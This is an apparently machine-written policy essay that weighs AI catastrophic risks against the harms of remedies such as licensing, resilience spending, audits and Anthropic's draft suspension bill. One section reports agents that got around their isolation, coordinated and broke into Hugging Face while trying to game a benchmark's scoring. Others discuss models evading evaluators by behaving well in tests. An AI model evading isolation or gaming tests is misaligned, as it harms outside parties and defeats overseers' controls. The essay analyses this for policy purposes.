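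How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on her access to it. Suppose she suspects that a model deliberately does badly on safety tests. She can reword the tests through a chat window and compare the answers. If the company lets her retrain the model, she can check whether it suddenly shows skills it had seemed to lack. She needs access to its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to look for signs that it recognises a test.

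She can already do all this with an open model, so the claim that only company staff can do deep safety research is too strong, at least while good open models exist. The claim is much more plausible for dangers that appear first in the most capable models, or that arise from training methods the companies keep secret.

A researcher who wants to show that Anthropic's safety claims are wrong needs access that the company can't easily refuse or withdraw. The usual reply to concerns about restricted access is that companies can give vetted outsiders access. Anthropic's verification programmes do this for security teams and life scientists, but Anthropic decides who qualifies, and these users mostly want the model's help with their own work.

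Under GAAIA, a bill in Congress, a government body, CAISI, would license outside auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The auditors would judge whether a company was following its own rules and doing enough about catastrophic risks. The current text apparently would not force the company to take their advice.

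Auditing would also leave most academics without access. Konwinski proposes a research commons, which would use public and charitable money to give scientists from many institutions computing power and the use of leading models. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still do a lot of safety research, because testing an existing model costs far less than training a new one. But the companies would have to let its scientists examine their models closely.

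## Can a costly remedy make a risk rank lower?

Rejecting a harmful licensing law doesn't reduce the risk of the pandemic it was meant to prevent. But legislators have limited money and time, and they have less reason to spend either on a danger they can do little about. Simple arithmetic shows when the harms of licensing should lower the pandemic's priority.

### Size, value and a worked example

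The size of a risk is its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000, for example, is an expected loss of $100. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, measures risk this way in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so he suggested in an earlier post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, averaging the expected loss over a range of estimates, such as those from a poll of experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too poorly grounded to guide policy, but numbers still help to show how the argument works.

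The value of a remedy is:

*expected loss removed − expected loss added elsewhere − direct cost*

A risk's priority for action depends on the value of the best remedy available against it. Direct costs, including inspectors' salaries, paperwork and delayed products, lower that value, as do side risks, such as a few companies gaining lasting control of an industry.

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineered pandemic has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 10. The spread of mass surveillance has a 50 percent chance of causing a loss of 10, for an expected loss of 5. Licensing would halve the chance of the pandemic, reducing its expected loss by 5. But licensing would also cost 2 and add a 1 percent chance of entrenched power, with a loss of 500, for another expected loss of 5. A privacy law would reduce the expected loss from surveillance by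 2 and cost 0.5.

| Policy | Loss removed | Loss added | Direct cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, against A | 5 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Privacy law, against B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DNA screening, against A | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

If licensing and the privacy law are the only options, B is the risk to act on first, although A is twice as large. To that extent, the argument from the remedy's harms is right. But if somebody then proposes screening DNA orders, which would cut A by a fifth with a harm of 0.3, A comes first again, although licensing is as harmful as before.

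A government with 0.8 to spend could pay for both screening and the privacy law, so the order would hardly matter. The order would matter if the government had only 0.5, because it couldn't pay for both.

Screening also lowers the value of licensing. Once screening has reduced A to 8, licensing can remove only 4, so its value falls from −2 to −3. People who fear licensing therefore have an extra reason to support cheap defences against pandemics, because each one weakens the case for licensing.

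### What if licensing isn't the best remedy?

To show that risk A deserves less priority than risk B, a critic would have to compare the best remedy for each. Showing that licensing is harmful rules out only one remedy. Some measures are acceptable even to people who disagree about much else. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) supports measures including transparency rules and independent audits. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three people who also wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

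People who rank catastrophe high can make the opposite mistake of treating the size of a risk as the value of addressing it. The rule in *AI is not normal technology*, probability multiplied by impact, measures only size. The value of addressing a risk also depends on how much of it a remedy would remove, and at what cost. If nobody could reduce a risk, spending more on remedies would achieve nothing, however large the risk.

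In the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander accuses them of attacking a remedy that hardly anybody wants, a ban on open-source AI that leaves corporate AI alone. He expects corporate models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so he would rather regulate the companies or have the United States and China agree to slow down. He thinks this "presents fewer tradeoffs" because such rules would reduce the dangers of both concentrated power and misaligned AI.

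In the example, suppose a rule for the largest companies halved A's probability, caused 2 in expected harm, and also lowered the existing chance of entrenched power by 0.2 percentage points. It would reduce the expected harm from A by 5 and from entrenched power by 1, so its net value would be 4, higher than any policy in the table. Alexander is right that the harms of one remedy don't carry over to the others. But he asserts that his preferred rules would spread power and gives little evidence for it. Rules for the largest companies could still protect them from smaller rivals, and governments that enforced a slowdown would need new powers over the industry.

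Bengio shares the sceptics' worry about power. He expects that very few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, which would give them immense power. He proposes forcing them to be more open about what their systems can do and to include outsiders in their governance, such as independent scientists and representatives of civil society. Trustworthy researchers would also get controlled access to the code. These measures would probably concentrate power less than a licence would, but a company's owners might still outvote the outsiders on its board. It is also unclear how much such a board would reduce the risk of a pandemic, since it would not control a terrorist who used the model.

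In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection, which the table leaves out. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They contrast licences with extra funding for defences, which restricts nobody, and say it is unclear how to quantify a violation of this principle.

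One could treat the principle as a limit on which remedies are allowed. A government that accepted it would rule out licensing, even if its value were 20, and choose the best remaining remedy. Risk A would then have lower priority if the remaining remedies were poor, but it would still be the larger risk. Alexander asks whether rules against discrimination by AI would meet the same standard, since reasonable people also disagree about them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that discrimination is better documented than catastrophe, but their principle would then depend on how strong the evidence for each risk is.

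### How the verdict on licensing depends on the risk

Licensing breaks even in the example if A's probability is 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. Halving the probability then removes an expected loss of 7, which equals the side risk of 5 plus the direct cost of 2. Licensing has a net benefit of 3 if the probability is 2 percent and a net loss of 4.5 if it is 0.5 percent.

Two people can agree on every harm of licensing and still disagree about whether to adopt it, just because one puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 percent and the other at 2 percent. The claim that licensing does more harm than good depends on an estimate of the risk, so using that claim as evidence that the risk is small is circular.

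The verdict depends just as much on the estimate of the side risk. If the chance of entrenched power were 0.6 percent rather than 1 percent, licensing would break even with A's probability still at 1 percent. Forecasts of lasting corporate dominance are no easier to check than forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Alexander makes a similar point about the systemic risks that Narayanan and Kapoor put first. He says that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and that we shouldn't need one before worrying about it.

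Howard argued in 2023 that licensing does most harm if AI turns out to be extremely powerful. This is a problem for the break-even calculation, which raises the probability of A, the pandemic, but leaves the side risk, entrenched power, unchanged. If the pandemic is more likely because AI is more likely to become powerful, entrenched power may be more likely for the same reason. If both probabilities double, licensing removes 10, adds 10 and costs 2, so its value is still −2. On these assumptions, licensing would not be justified however likely powerful AI became. A supporter would have to show that licensing prevents more harm than it causes if AI does become powerful.

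Anyone who imagines a bad enough disaster may seem able to justify almost any policy, even if the disaster is very unlikely. If A's loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, for example, licensing would break even at a probability of 0.0014 percent. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the possible loss is infinite.

Bengio replies that these probabilities are not tiny. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that nobody needs to assume an infinite loss, because many finite harms would be unacceptable. This is a good answer for those who trust the survey, but it supports paying attention to the risk more than it supports any particular remedy. A remedy could also cause an enormous loss, such as a tyranny that lasts for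 centuries, and anyone who counts remote chances of extinction should count remote chances of that too.

### Remedies that change the risk they target

So far, the harms of licensing have fallen outside A. But a remedy can also worsen the risk it targets, and then its harms do affect the size of that risk.

Suppose licensing halves the probability of A to 0.5 percent but raises the loss to 2,200 if a pandemic happens anyway. The expected loss from A then rises from 10 to 11, so licensing would be harmful even if it cost nothing and had no side risks.

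Narayanan makes this kind of argument in warning that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". One reason, according to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that relying on nonproliferation draws attention away from the places an attack would damage. A country that trusted its licences might neglect its hospitals and vaccine factories and be unable to cope with an attack once somebody stole a model.

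If licensing halves the probability of a shock, the loss has to more than double before the expected loss from A goes up. If the loss rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the expected loss still falls, to 7.5. Narayanan doesn't estimate the increase, so his claim might be true of shocks in general without licensing being counterproductive. The loss also depends on what the government does before the shock. If it used the time to build vaccine factories and this reduced the loss to 800, the expected loss would fall to 4.

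Alexander doubts that spreading AI widely would make society better at responding to shocks. He asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A few banks would be easier to give orders to, but a concentrated industry can also be easier to break all at once, so his example doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about a single flaw that affects everyone.

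Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation could also make AI systems more dangerous. Developers who don't trust users to decide what is safe may leave the decision to the model, which might then need a user's search history and other private data to judge whether a request is innocent. Companies would be giving their systems more autonomy and access in the name of safety. This is a reasonable objection to some safeguards built into models, but a licence needn't require those safeguards, and a regulator could refuse to license a system that needed such access.

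*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a collection of very short stories about how regulation might make a catastrophe more likely. In one, a safety researcher is worried about abilities that nobody has fully explored in a new model. Her manager makes her work instead on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes that problem. In another, regulators refuse a small group the computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, but approve requests from big companies and defence contractors. In a third, the United States shuts down its AI companies and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.

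The stories are not evidence that any of this will happen, and their author does not expect all of them to come true. The story about the safety researcher is the most convincing because so little has to go wrong for it to happen. Her time is limited, so every hour she spends on a badly chosen test is one she can't spend on the danger. If licensing took up enough of this time to raise A's probability from 1 to 1.1 percent, it would add 1 to A's expected loss, before counting licensing's other harms.

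Companies might also avoid the tests. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that they will pass off a new, more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to escape expensive certification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX 8, a new version of an old airliner. The regulator would then know less about the most dangerous models than if companies had no reason to disguise them.

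Supporters of regulation sometimes answer that the danger is so great that governments have to try something. In the comments under *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post that calls governments poor stewards of AI risk, one reader summed up the supporters' position as "we have to try", since a world without regulation would be "even more doomed". The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he didn't think the supporters had thought much about how regulatory capture could make the risk harder to reduce.

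The arithmetic supports Ngo. If A's probability were 20 percent, its size would be 200. A law that cut the probability to 10 percent would reduce the size by 100, but one that raised it to 22 percent would add 20. When a danger is greater, a law that reduces it does more good and a law that increases it does more harm, so the size of the danger is not a reason to support a law whose effects are unclear.

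But these backfiring remedies don't show that catastrophe deserves less concern. If Narayanan is right about shocks, adopting nonproliferation increases a country's catastrophic risk, so a sceptic who expects his government to adopt it should worry more about catastrophe.

### Should people keep quiet about a large risk?

Remedies can also matter when deciding what to say in public. Suppose a research institute concludes that A is the largest risk. It expects that if it publishes its ranking, there is a 40 percent chance that a frightened legislature will adopt licensing and a 20 percent chance that it will adopt screening. Licensing is worth −2 and screening 1.7, so publication has an expected value of −0.46. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be +0.28.

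In the negative-value case, the institute has a reason to keep quiet, but it has learned nothing new about A. The size of A is still 10, and the institute should give that number to a colleague who asks for its private opinion. It can also publish the ranking together with its view of the remedies. If it said both that A was the largest risk and that licensing would make things worse, the legislature might be less likely to pick the wrong policy.

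Many readers would still guess that it wanted strict controls, because they are used to hearing warnings about AI and calls for control from the same people. *AI regulation is unsafe* points out that people who worry about AI safety also tend to call for government control, and argues that the two shouldn't go together.

Keeping quiet about a risk to avoid a harmful remedy also does harm. A DNA supplier deciding whether to screen its orders needs to know how large the risk is. Once readers learn that an institute adjusts its rankings for political effect, they will trust the next ranking less. Someone who wants licensing likewise has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

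The risk of a bad reaction also varies. No country responded to the 2023 statement on extinction by licensing every advanced model, but the US export-control order of June 2026 shows that officials can abruptly restrict a model that alarms them.

Some people asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because they feared it would draw all public attention away from harms to human rights that AI is already causing. He replied that nobody asks climate campaigners to be silent for the sake of the campaign against child labour. He would understand the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he thinks they don't. He also expects both groups to want much the same thing, which is public oversight of AI.

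The philosopher Huw Price responds in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) to a *Nature* editorial that made the same request of everyone. He asks why people shouldn't care about both the short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

Some evidence supports Bengio. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This makes it less likely that warnings simply distract the public. But the institute's problem is mostly about legislators, regulators and research funders, who have to divide a fixed number of hearings or grants, and the finding doesn't show how warnings affect them.

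### What if no remedy is acceptable?

Now suppose screening doesn't work and licensing is the only known remedy for A. On the numbers above, the government should not control AI models to address A and should spend its money on the privacy law. It may still want to pay for research on A.

Suppose A's 1 percent probability is an average, because experts think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. Licensing would be worth −6.5 at 0.1 percent and 2.5 at 1.9 percent. The average is −2, so a government that has to decide today should reject licensing. But if a study could reveal the true figure first, the government would adopt licensing only if the figure was 1.9 percent. That gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining 2.5, so the study is worth up to 1.25.

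This works only if the study could change the decision. If everyone already agreed that the probability was between 0.5 and 1.2 percent, licensing would be a bad idea throughout that range, so a more exact figure wouldn't help anyone decide on it. Research could still look for a better remedy. A project with a 10 percent chance of finding a vaccine technology that halved A at a cost of 1 would be worth 0.4.

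Narayanan and Kapoor have their own reason to support such research, since they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further study might rule it out. Their other example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that it had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled that out. Observing the asteroid was well worthwhile, even though nobody had to launch a spacecraft to deflect it. If catastrophic misalignment is a similar case, it should rank low for drastic action and high for research.

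They do want governments to fund more research on AI's risks, but they complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models can do and neglects questions such as how criminals actually use them. Alexander objects that the sceptics' concerns already get far more attention. He estimates that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences.

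They are partly addressing different questions, because even many papers on biased hiring software would not show how terrorists use chatbots. In the example, the most useful study for someone deciding about licensing would be one that could move the estimate of A's probability across the 1.4 percent threshold. A study of how terrorists use chatbots might well do that.

Research also takes time, and the catastrophe could happen before it is finished. Alexander compares the sceptics to commentators who thought in early March 2020 that a global coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about. He thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof. He chose a case in which the worriers were right, and he more or less admits this by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. But he only asks people not to treat uncertainty as safety. In early 2020,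 a government that was unsure about the virus could have bought masks and tests without closing schools.

Bengio adds that laws and treaties take years to prepare, while powerful AI could arrive sooner than expected, so he wants governments to invest immediately in measuring the risk and developing ways to reduce it. He also says that even lowering the probability of a catastrophe would be a win. This is wrong for licensing in the example, which halves the probability but still does more harm than good.

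## Can catastrophic risk be reduced without concentrating power?

The harms of licensing lower a risk's priority only if no better remedy is available. Possible alternatives include defences for places an attack would damage, such as hospitals, and duties for AI developers that don't require them to get permission. Each gives somebody more power, though usually much less than a licensing board would have.

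### Measures for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to govern AI | Research on AI's risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government |
| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers |
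| Spreading AI and control over it | Competition, open models, AI for defenders, several regulators instead of one |

They call the measures in the first three rows "no regret" policies, though they admit that those in the last row might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who fears superintelligence can therefore support most of the list. But measures such as protecting a free press do little to stop a virus, and most of the direct protection against catastrophe comes from the third row.

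One such defence is screening DNA orders, which reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic. A terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and screening makes the materials harder to get. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that governments require screening by DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These companies would check orders for "known or predicted hazards" and verify the customer. Checking for predicted hazards matters because an attacker could alter a dangerous sequence until it no longer matched any list of known hazards.

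Screening gives suppliers, and whoever decides what counts as dangerous, some power over biologists, who might wait longer for an unusual but innocent order. This power is small compared with the power to decide who may build AI. The greater weakness is that an attacker can go to the least careful supplier, so even if 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, a determined attacker needs to find only the twentieth. Nobody can measure how many real terrorists screening would stop, but in their reply for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, which would at least reveal gaps in the screening.

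Hardening hospitals and utilities against hackers doesn't have this weakness, because each secured hospital is safer even if others do nothing. Anthropic wants governments to send engineers to water utilities, school districts and rural electricity cooperatives, and to stockpile power grid parts that would take a long time to replace after an attack.

The evidence for this approach is mostly historical. Fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. They are free to everyone, including criminals, but defenders have benefited more because they have better access to their own systems. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a worse period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defences caught up. This history is mainly about software companies, and a rural hospital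 without a security team can't do much with a free fuzzer.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, spread money and influence among independent researchers instead of concentrating power. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to cover more than technology companies' products. But most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers through Project Glasswing were still unpatched in early November, which suggests that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Paying for repairs would probably help more than paying for more reports.

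Early warning gives defenders time. A network that can detect unfamiliar viruses, for example in sewage, lets a government hand out masks and start on a vaccine sooner. For cyberattacks, Anthropic proposes a threat-intelligence service that would work with the intelligence agencies and combine their information with what AI companies learn from monitoring abuse. It also wants to encourage companies to retain data for a short time to support this service. Officials could then learn what some people had asked their chatbots. This measure against catastrophe could therefore increase surveillance, one of the systemic risks that Narayanan and Kapoor rank higher, unless the law strictly limited who could see the data.

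Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces the chance that a developer hides a dangerous model, and it gives employees more power against their managers, at almost no public expense. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that it could win large majorities in both parties, as could mandatory incident reporting. But employees can report only what they have noticed. Protection for outside researchers is similarly limited because they can test only the models they can access.

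### Who would pay, and how soon?

Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience requires significant investment but is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. They don't quantify either, but taxpayers and utility customers would pay for much of the investment in resilience.

In their Knight Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have neglected resilience. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, many agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and schools. The US government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a model takes one order from the executive branch, and the burden falls on the companies that create the danger, which many people find satisfying. Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action by May 2026 even on transparency and auditing, where sceptics and worriers agree.

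This weakens the resilience argument against licensing. Critics who favour screening and vaccine factories over licences should compare licensing with the defences a government is likely to fund, not the best ones imaginable. Supporters of licensing should likewise judge it by how officials would use it in practice.

Some defences will also arrive late whatever Congress does. Anthropic points out that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build and that nobody can set them up during a crisis.

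One argument for paying doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents, each far smaller than a national catastrophe, and argues that countries should compete on AI's benefits minus these losses.

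In a made-up example, a country that gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents is worse off than one that gains 80 and loses 10. This gives companies and finance ministries a selfish reason to invest in resilience. But Jackson sets aside extreme scenarios such as human extinction. Defences that pay for themselves by preventing ordinary accidents could still be much too small for an engineered pandemic.

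### The break-in at Hugging Face

Resilience protects the targets of an attack, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside a leading developer, OpenAI. The company was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

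In its own report that August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

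Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation is appealing if AI may become superintelligent, because governments can monitor a few developers more easily than thousands. In this incident, one of those few developers took a week to recognise its own agents, and by then the victim had already disclosed it publicly. No terrorist was involved and nobody had leaked any weights. Some of the models were still unreleased, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, so a ban on open weights would not have helped. A licence might have helped if it had required a tested barrier between the agents and the internet, but not if it had only reduced the number of developers.

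The incident shows that keeping a powerful model private protects the public only as well as the company's own controls work. It is not an argument for open models, though, because if hundreds of people had been running similar agents on their own computers, no single company could have contained them.

The incident also bears on the dispute about misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that misinterprets its instructions to fail early, when little is at stake, so that its owners can redesign it. The incident partly fits that expectation, since the agents misbehaved in a test and caused no catastrophe. But the test harmed an outside company, even though isolation was supposed to make it safe. The most worrying detail is that so many agents got around their isolation together, because developers rely on isolation to study systems they don't yet trust. The incident provides much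 less evidence about AI that hides its intentions until it can seize control, because the agents had a narrow aim if METR is right about their motive.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the main defences against misalignment are the same hardened systems that protect against human attackers. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this argument, because the company noticed and investigated the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face is a software company with its own security team, and it had an open model to help with the analysis, whereas a small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion at all.

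### Audits and embedded evaluators

A transparency law makes an AI developer publish what its models can do and how it manages the danger, without requiring it to get a licence. Under Anthropic's framework, the largest developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Disclosure shifts some power to the public, journalists and competitors. It doesn't directly prevent harm, because a company can honestly describe a danger and continue what it was doing.

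The reports also have to be comparable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on prerequisites that OpenAI leaves unstated. Standard tests are probably one of them. If one company measures how well its model plans a virus and another measures how well its model answers textbook questions, their reports are hard to compare.

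An auditor who sees enough can check whether the company's account is true. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has gone further so far. It first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business with it, and Anthropic pays for the work. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

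METR has more independence under its arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But so far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

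Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Embedded evaluators partly address the harms of secrecy because they let outsiders check secret information without making it public.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible partners but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme falls short of Altman's promise because it doesn't give them employee-level access.

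In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed METR's access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that those inspectors come in teams and have decades of practice behind them. The analogy also fails because METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank regulator can order a bank to stop.

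That limit is also why embedded evaluators concentrate so little power. METR's influence is growing, though, since it works with both companies and has investigated incidents at both. If a few nonprofits end up judging every leading developer, the public will depend on their judgement, and anything they all overlook will go unnoticed at every developer. Several competing evaluators would reduce this danger, although companies might then look for the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

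Under the White House accord of September, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No federal law requires any of this, so the companies can still withdraw.

### A court that can stop a model

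In October Anthropic privately circulated a bill that would make some of these duties law and add a way to halt a model. The bill would reportedly require an evaluator who finds an imminent danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. According to CNA, the judge could suspend it only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

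The word "imminent" is more restrictive than the 50-death threshold that some coverage put in the headline, such as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe, and any serious pandemic would exceed it. But a terrorist with a model's help might need a year to make a virus, so a judge could decide that the danger was real but not imminent. If the developer had published the weights, a later order would come too late. The judge would also have to decide how probable the deaths must be. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, but the company's lawyers would argue that the deaths will probably not happen.

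The Hugging Face break-in shows how slow the procedure could be. It lasted three days, so an evaluator who finished her assessment on the first day could have met the 72-hour deadline just as the attack ended. The break-in might not have qualified anyway, since according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident that the leading developers have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill is about future risk, so the government could still argue that the same agents would do worse next time, but it would need evidence that this was about to happen.

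Anthropic was earlier open to stronger powers. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. One option in Anthropic's framework would have let an agency seek a ban on new releases from a company that gave its evaluator too little time or access. The reported bill would block a model only if it posed an imminent danger, so a company could apparently obstruct its evaluator without risking a block on its releases.

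The bill's effect on power is mixed. Having to persuade a judge would restrain officials who wanted to punish a company, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. If the bill also limited the government's older powers, officials could not repeat the June order that forced Anthropic to switch off two models. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators partly because one of them may fail, whereas the bill would give most of the responsibility to one department. Developers could also pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hoped for another contract might still be lenient.

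Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. The bill was still an early private draft in early November, and stronger bills have since appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, requiring approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

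President Trump opposes binding rules for AI. As Wiblin points out, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate to override a veto, and the Democrats will have 56 seats there in January.

### Trading antitrust protection for open models

The leading AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Competitors normally risk prosecution if they coordinate, because they might also agree to raise prices or exclude a rival. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

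The exemption alone would strengthen the largest companies, and the releases are meant to offset this. American developers publish open models when it suits them, so a start-up can't plan around the next one. A schedule would let it plan, and competition between the companies that host open models would keep prices down. The proposal would also offer an alternative to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. When CAISI tried common jailbreaks in 2025, the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, which suggests that part of the difference comes from developers' choices rather than from openness.

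Still, the proposal would do more to spread power than to reduce catastrophic risk. Cooperation could make theft harder and help companies share warnings about new attacks. But attackers would get the published models too, and they could remove the safeguards. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, but it admits that the range of such models may be narrow. If no model met both conditions, the evaluators would have to either pass a dangerous model or fail every competitive one, which would end the open releases while the companies kept cooperating.

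### Which catastrophes would still get through?

These measures are weakest against a system that escapes control inside a developer and acts faster than anyone can respond. Anthropic says that resilience to loss of control is "less mature" than the defences against biological and cyber risks. DNA screening would still help if the system tried to order a virus. Hardened utilities would slow the system down, but they would fail if it could find new flaws faster than people could repair the old ones. Evaluators would miss the danger if the system behaved well in every test, and their favourable report might encourage the company to trust it.

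An attacker could also start a pandemic before a country has built its stockpiles and vaccine factories, and then even an excellent ten-year plan wouldn't protect anyone. Screening would also fail if the attacker found a supplier that doesn't do it.

Rules for developers leave another gap. Anthropic's framework covers a company only if it trains very large models and has either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A smaller laboratory with an unusually efficient and dangerous model would be exempt. A foreign developer that ignored American law would, in practice, escape the rules too. A country would have to rely on its downstream defences against either one.

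A government could try to close the first gap by using the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast models improve. But officials who control the pace of a company's research have at least as much power over it as a licensing board does. Someone who mainly fears terrorists and hackers can therefore reject licensing and still have many ways to reduce catastrophic risk. The remedies that concentrate little power leave much of the danger in place for someone who mainly fears a sudden loss of control inside a developer.

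## Should governments rank risks or rank remedies?

American environmental officials faced this question long before anyone proposed licensing AI models. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for smog, sewage, pesticides, abandoned chemical dumps and much else, and it could not afford to do everything Congress had told it to do. Its managers tried ranking the problems by risk, and critics replied that they should have been comparing solutions instead.

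### Thirty-one problems in order

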